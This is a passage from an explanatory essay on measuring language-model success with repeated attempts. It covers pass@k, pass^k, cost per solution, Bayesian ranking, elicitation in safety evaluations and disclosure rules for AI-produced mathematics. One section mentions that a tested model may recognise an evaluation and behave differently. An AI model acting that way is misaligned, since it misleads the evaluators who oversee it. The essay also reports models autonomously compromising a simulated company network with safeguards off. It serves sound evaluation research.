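Changing a number in the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only three to eight percentage points. The two larger judges mostly rejected solutions whose final answer was wrong, but they accepted more of them when the reasoning contained the same wrong number. The original judge accepted most wrong answers either way.

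This seriously weakens CoT-Pass@k as evidence of valid reasoning, but it doesn't show that Wen and colleagues' result was an illusion. A reader might also excuse a single changed number as a slip. The measure does detect some difference between older and newer models' work, since a judge approved 61.6% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5 models, compared with 94.8% from newer ones. The judge may be rejecting disorganised or incomplete solutions, which need not contain a mathematical error.

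CoT-Pass@k adds little to ordinary pass@k for newer models. With 64 attempts per problem, the two scores differed by an average of 19.7 percentage points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer ones, the largest of which had nine billion parameters. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that CoT-Pass@k can't settle whether reinforcement learning extends reasoning. Comparing models on Lean proofs would avoid the problem.

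### Longer training and training for variety

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. Wen and colleagues cite two projects with different results. ProRL trained for longer and found new reasoning patterns but also some loss of pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron reported higher pass@k for k up to 1,024. It had a lasting advantage on a later version of LiveCodeBench, one of the benchmarks on which Yue and colleagues had found the opposite.

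Yue and colleagues explicitly left open whether more training could take a model beyond the abilities of its original version. Their experiments covered models of at most 32 billion parameters, all now old. On FrontierMath, later models solved problems that no earlier run had solved, but they differed from earlier models in much more than their reinforcement learning.

The narrowing may also depend on the training method. In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) accept that standard methods narrow a model's range. Their method mainly penalises wrong answers, and it rewards a correct answer more when the model rarely finds one. They report better pass@k on five mathematics benchmarks.

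Training directly on pass@k might seem the obvious way to preserve rare successes. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues against it. For a single problem, differentiating 1 − (1 − p)^k gives

change in pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k − 1) × change in p

Any small change that improves pass@k on that problem therefore also improves pass@1, so training on pass@k gives the model no new direction to search. The multiplier is largest when p is near zero, but then the model rarely produces a success to learn from. If p is 0.1% and training uses eight attempts at a time, all eight fail 99.2% of the time. Yu concludes that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but may be a poor training objective.

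The equation covers one problem at a time. Across a whole training set, the multiplier gives more weight to problems with a low p, so the objective can still change what the model learns. Yu's argument also implies that a rare success may be good evidence of what a model could soon learn to do reliably. At p = 0.1%, about one in 125 batches of eight attempts contains a success, and each success is an example that can raise p.

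### Whether repeated failure shows inability

A good golfer can miss an easy putt and still have the ability to make it. One failure is therefore weak evidence against an ability. Repeated failures are stronger evidence, but only about the conditions of those attempts.

Taşaltı and colleagues ran small Qwen3.5 models 64 times on each of the 30 problems from AIME 2026, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens per attempt. At least one attempt succeeded on 12 of the problems (40%). When they raised the limit to about 65,000 tokens, that number rose to 29 (96.7%). With the higher limit, the models could therefore solve about 17 problems that they had failed 64 times in a row with the lower one.

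The statistics of the first experiment were correct. Sixty-four failures put p below about 4.6%, and with 16,000 tokens it probably was that low. But most attempts ran out of tokens before giving an answer, so the models were like the tennis player without a racquet. Nobody could have learned this from the number of failures alone.

A model that fails repeatedly on one wording of a question may still succeed on another. In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026), Le, Nguyen and colleagues reworded each training question in three ways without changing its meaning. In one example, a model used four different methods for four versions of a question about compound interest. Training on the reworded questions raised average pass@32 by 4.97% and 4.35% for two small Qwen3 models.

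*Hard or Just Unreached?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, goes further by changing a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers took problems from two mathematics benchmarks that four open models had failed to solve in six samples. They then ran the models six more times without random sampling. One run always chose the most likely token, and the other five did the same with small changes to the activations. Depending on the model and benchmark, the six runs together solved between 10.3% and 22.9% of these problems. The run without internal changes solved at most 6%.

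Six failures are compatible with a p of up to 39%, so "never solved" is a weak label here. Six more ordinary samples would also have solved some of the problems, about 26% of them if p were 5%. The result still shows that six failures don't mean a problem is out of reach.

The researchers don't claim that the unmodified model would reach these solutions in normal use. Whether the successes show an ability of the original model depends on how much the internal changes contributed. They may have removed an obstacle to an ability the model already had, much as a glass packed in foam is fragile even though it won't break when struck until the foam is removed. But a large enough change to the activations would amount to building a different model.

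Failure is better evidence of inability when researchers have varied the conditions and can explain why the model fails. Brown and colleagues, for example, suspected that the Pythia models failed because their training data lacked code. Without an explanation, a long run of failures supports only the narrower claim that the model is unlikely to solve the problem with the prompt, harness and limit used.

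### Whether the success belongs to the model or the search

Suppose again that a model proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts and Lean identifies the valid proof. The strongest case for crediting the model is that it wrote every line of the proof, and that the same search with random tokens would not find a proof in any realistic time.

We can estimate in bits how much the model and the selection each contribute. In the ten-step example, picking out one proof from 50^10 possibilities takes about 56 bits. Choosing one output from 1,000 supplies at most 10 bits, so the model must supply at least 46. Human mathematicians also discard many failed ideas, and we still credit them with their theorems.

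The split depends on the task and on what the model is compared with. A multiple-choice question with five options needs only about 2.3 bits, and checking five tries against an answer key can supply them all. Even for the long proof, the newer model contributes only about 3.3 bits more than an older prover that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

The strongest case for crediting the model together with its search is that the model alone did not deliver a usable proof. It produced 1,000 texts, of which 999 were wrong, and it may have presented all of them with equal confidence. A mathematician usually recognises most of their own failed ideas before publishing, but here Lean identified the failures. Jaster's success view also favours the combination if a whole search with Lean counts as one situation.

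Each side can show that the proof would not have appeared without the part it favours, so showing that a part was necessary can't decide between them. Which part deserves credit depends on what the credit is for. The model deserves most of the credit for the ideas in a long proof, because the search supplied little of the information. The ability to produce a valid proof of that theorem when asked belongs to the model with its checker and budget, because the model alone nearly always fails.

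If reinforcement learning raises the model's chance of proving the theorem on a single attempt from 0.1% to 50%, the model will often produce the same proof on its first attempt. The model will then have the ability on its own, although it will have gained it through a search during training.

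## Which measure fits which claim, and what to disclose

A person who asks a chatbot one question and acts on the answer needs a model with a high pass@1, because they won't see a second attempt and may not notice if the first is wrong. A mathematician can use Lean to reject failed proofs, so a model that rarely succeeds may still be useful if running it many times costs little. A shop that lets an agent issue refunds without supervision has no chance to discard failures before they take effect, so each one may lose it money or a customer.

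### Success on every attempt

The measure that suits the shop is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. It comes from tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. For independent attempts at one task,

pass^k = p^k

If a model's success rate p on a task is 50%, its pass@8 is 1 − 0.5^8, or about 99.6%, and its pass^8 is 0.5^8, or about 0.4%. An agent needs a p of about 98.7% for a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, and about 99.9% for the same chance of a hundred in a row.

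Over a whole benchmark, the gap between pass@8 and pass^8 shows how much the results vary from run to run. A model that always completes the same half of the tasks scores 50% on both. The shop could safely use that model if it knew which tasks to give it.

As with pass@k, putting an estimated p into the formula gives a biased result. If six of ten recorded attempts succeeded, 0.6^3 gives a pass^3 of 21.6%. The unbiased method divides the number of ways to draw three successes, C(6, 3) = 20, by the number of ways to draw any three attempts, C(10, 3) = 120, which gives 16.7%.

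### Solutions per dollar

If each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, resampling until the first success costs c/p on average. Suppose one model costs two cents per attempt and proves a theorem 1% of the time, while another costs $5 and proves it 90% of the time. With Lean as the checker, a proof costs $2 on average from the cheap model and $5.56 from the expensive one. If a mathematician had to read every attempt instead, and each reading took $20 of their time, a proof would cost about $2,000 from the cheap model and $28 from the expensive one.

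When there are many theorems to prove, the order of the attempts matters too. *More Bang for the Buck* uses a measure called coverage@cost, the expected number of different problems solved within a total budget. Retrying each problem until it is solved does badly on this measure, as the earlier example of easy and hard problems showed. The paper's alternative, Reset-and-Discard, makes one attempt at each problem, removes those it solves and sends the rest to the back of the queue.

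This works because problems with fewer failures are more likely to be easy. The paper proves that moving on after every attempt is at least as good as moving on after any larger fixed number of attempts, however difficulty varies across the problems.

The difference can be very large. On the invented set of 400 problems from the discussion of pass@k, with 100 problems at each of p = 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, a hundred rounds of Reset-and-Discard solve about 174 problems in about 26,800 attempts. Taking the problems in random order and retrying each until it is solved would solve about 12 in the same number of attempts.

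When the share of a benchmark left unsolved after k attempts per problem falls as k^(−α) with α below 1, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite. If each problem is retried until it is solved, the number of problems solved grows as the budget to the power α. At α = 0.5, quadrupling the budget doubles the number solved, whereas with Reset-and-Discard it quadruples the number solved, as long as untried problems remain.

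These results assume that the checker is perfect and that all problems are equally valuable. The second assumption doesn't hold for a mathematician who wants one particular theorem and so has no reason to move on to others.

### Estimating p instead of pass@k

Developers often use pass@k to rank models. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) argues that these rankings are unstable when each model has had few attempts. It proposes using Bayesian statistics to estimate the success probability p and its uncertainty. This method starts with a prior, meaning how plausible each value of p is considered before testing, and updates it with the results.

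Their default prior treats every p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After c successes in n attempts at a question, the estimate is

m = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

and its standard deviation is the square root of m(1 − m)/(n + 3). Three successes in four attempts give an estimate of 67%, plus or minus 18 percentage points. Averaging over many questions makes the margin much smaller. Hariri and colleagues recommend not declaring a winner when two models' ranges overlap.

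They tested the method on four sets of competition problems, with 80 attempts per question from each of 11 models. They then resampled these attempts to see how many it took for the ranking of the models to match the one from all 80 and stay the same. On two of the sets, their method needed about 44 and 27 attempts on average, while the best version of pass@k needed about 70 and 49. On the 2025 AIME problems, 80 attempts were not reliably enough for either method.

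Ranking models with similar accuracy takes even more attempts. In a simulation with 30 questions, two imaginary models had true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 attempts per question, the estimates ranked them correctly only 84% of the time. Raising that to about 95% took 199 attempts per question.

This is good evidence that pass@k is an inefficient way to find out which model has the higher pass@1. But the reference ranking was based on average accuracy over 80 attempts, so the experiment couldn't show that pass@k is the wrong measure for someone who will make k attempts. With the default prior, the Bayesian method produces the same ranking as average accuracy, but adds a margin of error.

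The default prior is a poor choice for very hard problems. It implies that three attempts would solve about three quarters of them, but GPT-6 Astra resolved only five of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, averaging about three attempts at each. After three failures, the formula still gives a p of 20%. Hariri and colleagues allow priors based on earlier results, such as those of an older version of the model. In their simulations, this improved rankings when the new model had few attempts, but too much old data made rankings worse as attempts accumulated.

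### Retries in safety evaluation

A safety evaluator may want to know whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. If an attacker can retry, one success may be enough, so the relevant measure is pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts the attacker can make. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. An evaluator who makes ten attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no success, even though an attacker who makes 500 has a 99.3% chance of at least one.

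Evaluators therefore treat retries as part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that prompts, tools and other aids can improve a finished model, and that careful elicitation helps evaluators avoid underestimating it.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added earlier data from two cybersecurity tests. Each run had a token budget 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. On the five main benchmarks, the model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, software told the model whether each answer was right. In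 the other, the software only confirmed that it had saved the answer.

Repeated submission raised scores on all five benchmarks, and larger token budgets helped substantially on several. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks, so a small fixed budget may understate a new model more than an old one. The condition with feedback is realistic only for an attacker who can tell whether an attempt worked. Someone trying to break into a computer usually can, but an attacker attempting other kinds of harm may have no quick way to check.

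Running more attempts can't always make up for stopping each one too early. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* finds that the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed varies relatively little between runs of the same task. So if a task takes around five million tokens, an evaluator who stops every run at one million will see almost only failures, however many runs they make. AISI found in its cybersecurity tests that each doubling of tokens per attempt raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

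A set of failures is more reassuring the more often the same procedure would succeed with a model that has the dangerous ability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability, and that a model without it never succeeds. If a model with the ability would succeed in 5% of attempts, ten failures lower the evaluator's estimate only to 37%. If it would succeed in half of all attempts, ten failures lower the estimate to 0.1%.

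*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends using a positive control, a model known to have the ability, to measure how often such a model passes. It warns that if the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves differently, its failures are weaker evidence that it lacks the ability than the control suggests. The evaluator also needs to know how often a model without the ability would pass. If both kinds of model pass equally often, the result provides no evidence either way, and the scoring is probably too lenient.

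Companies' safety policies address elicitation in varying detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades them partly on whether a company's testers try as hard as an attacker would. One company scored 75% on this point. Its policy tied testers' effort to attackers' resources and listed techniques such as extra training and multi-agent setups, but the company didn't specify what resources it assumed attackers would have.

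With enough use, a model can cause some harms without an attacker. Kazdan and colleagues note that some AI systems have billions of interactions a day. If a model does something harmful once in a million interactions, it will do so about 1,000 times per billion. An evaluator who made 10,000 attempts would have only a 1% chance of seeing it, which is why Kazdan and colleagues wanted to predict rare outcomes from small samples.

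### Runs, conditions and median cost

AISI's December 2026 results on Zero Energy, a test that uses a simulated company network, are a good example of reporting. The network is better defended than the institute's earlier ones and has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026) gives the numbers in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

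| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

AISI also disclosed that it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that the network had no active defenders, and that a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The results therefore show what the models can do in those conditions, but not what a member of the public could get from the models.

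Twelve successes in twelve runs mean that p is probably above 78%, by the same 5% standard used earlier for repeated failures. At such a high p, the choice between pass@1 and pass@k hardly matters. GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11 is slightly harder to interpret because it excludes unfinished runs. If one unfinished run counted as a failure, the rate would be 11 out of 12.

The newer models' successes also serve as a positive control, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failures more informative. If no model had solved Zero Energy, the cause might have been a faulty test or too small a budget.

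The "five hours" in Constantin's headline comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took about three times as long and cost about three times as much. An attacker can't choose to have the fastest run, so the median is a better guide to what an attack would cost.

### Tests that count a pupil's tries

Long before language models, teachers scored retries with answer-until-correct tests. In the 1920s, the American psychologist Sidney Pressey built a machine for multiple-choice tests. On one setting, it stayed on each question until the pupil pressed the right key, and a counter recorded every press. In a later version, the pupil scratches options off a card one at a time until a mark appears under the right one.

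Every pupil eventually gets every answer right, so the teacher scores the number of tries instead of the share of correct answers. With four options, a question might be worth three points on the first try, two on the second, one on the third and none on the fourth. A pupil who guesses without repeating an option averages 2.5 tries and 1.5 points. A pupil who can rule out two options averages 1.5 tries and 2.5 points. An ordinary test would give the second pupil nothing for choosing the wrong one of the two remaining options, even though that pupil knew more than someone who guessed at random.

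A benchmark for language models could likewise publish how many attempts each problem took and, for problems the model never solved, the limit on attempts. The comparison with a school test is inexact because a pupil needs at most four tries and has no reason to repeat a rejected option, while a resampled model can make the same mistake a thousand times. A school test also averages over many questions, whereas a single theorem gives only one count.

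### What mathematicians ask AI companies to disclose

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) formed at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 2026, after OpenAI approached some of its members about an advisory board. They set up an independent group instead. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, and AGMAI says they accept no payment for the work. Its immediate task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of new results.

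After a survey that drew more than 600 replies, the group published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September. For results that no human yet understands, it asks companies to publish the following about each one:

- the name of the model and the prompts
- a chain of thought, which may be a summary
- the time taken and the estimated cost of the computing
- how the company came to use AI on that problem.

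A company that releases many results at once should also explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve. The group wants companies to formalise proofs in Lean as far as possible, include a file for Comparator, and state clearly what remains unformalised. It also asks them to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

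OpenAI drew on this advice for its release a week later, which covered 372 problems and included the number OpenAI had attempted. But OpenAI didn't name the model, and it supplied only ten summaries of the model's reasoning, whereas AGMAI had asked for one per result.

A company could comply fully with AGMAI's list without disclosing how many attempts it made at each problem or when it would have given up. It could report the time and cost of only the successful attempt, and readers would not know whether that was the first attempt or the fiftieth. The phrase "comparable difficulty" also lets the company decide which failures to count.

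The June 2026 Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics is addressed mainly to researchers. According to Scientific American, its most important recommendations include disclosing the use of AI and having all papers peer-reviewed. Disclosing that a paper used AI is a useful minimum, but it doesn't tell readers how often the same method fails.

### A reporting list

Readers can interpret a success much better if the announcement covers seven points.

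| Point | What to state |
|---|---|
| Attempted set | Every problem tried, including the failures, and how and when someone chose them |
| Attempts per problem | The number for each problem, solved or not, and what one attempt contains |
| Stopping rule | What ended the attempts at a problem, and whether the rule was set in advance |
| Budget | The limits on tokens, time and money, and the total spent, including on failures |
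| Checker | What accepted the solution, and who confirmed that the formal statement has the intended meaning |
| Human input | All prompts, hints, restarts and corrections |
| Selection | Who or what chose the published solution, and from how many |

Where possible, researchers should fix the limits before they start, or they may stop at whatever number makes the model look best. For tests of whether a model resists harmful requests, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends setting several attempt limits in advance and reporting the success rate at each. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluations to report scores across a range of computing budgets. A stopping rule can depend on precision instead of success. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough.

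The researcher in the first section announced that "the model proved the theorem" after trying 20 theorems, at 20 cents per attempt, and giving up on 19 of them. With the missing details filled in, and a small follow-up test added, the announcement might read:

> The model proved one of 20 theorems on a list fixed before the first run. Each attempt was one complete proof, written from the same prompt without tools, hints or error reports. Attempts at each theorem stopped after the first proof that Lean accepted or after 500 failures. The model succeeded on attempt 138 at the theorem it proved. The 9,638 attempts cost $1,928 in total. A mathematician compared the Lean statement with the original theorem, and Comparator confirmed that the proof matched the Lean statement and used only the standard axioms. Lean accepted no other proof, so nobody selected this one from several. In 200 further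 attempts at the same theorem, which cost another $40, Lean accepted two proofs.

The follow-up test gives an unbiased estimate of 1% for p on the proved theorem, with a 95% range of about 0.1% to 3.6%. Finding the proof cost $1,928 including spending on the other theorems, or $27.60 excluding it. Another researcher could run a different model on the same 20 theorems under the same limits to see whether it does better.
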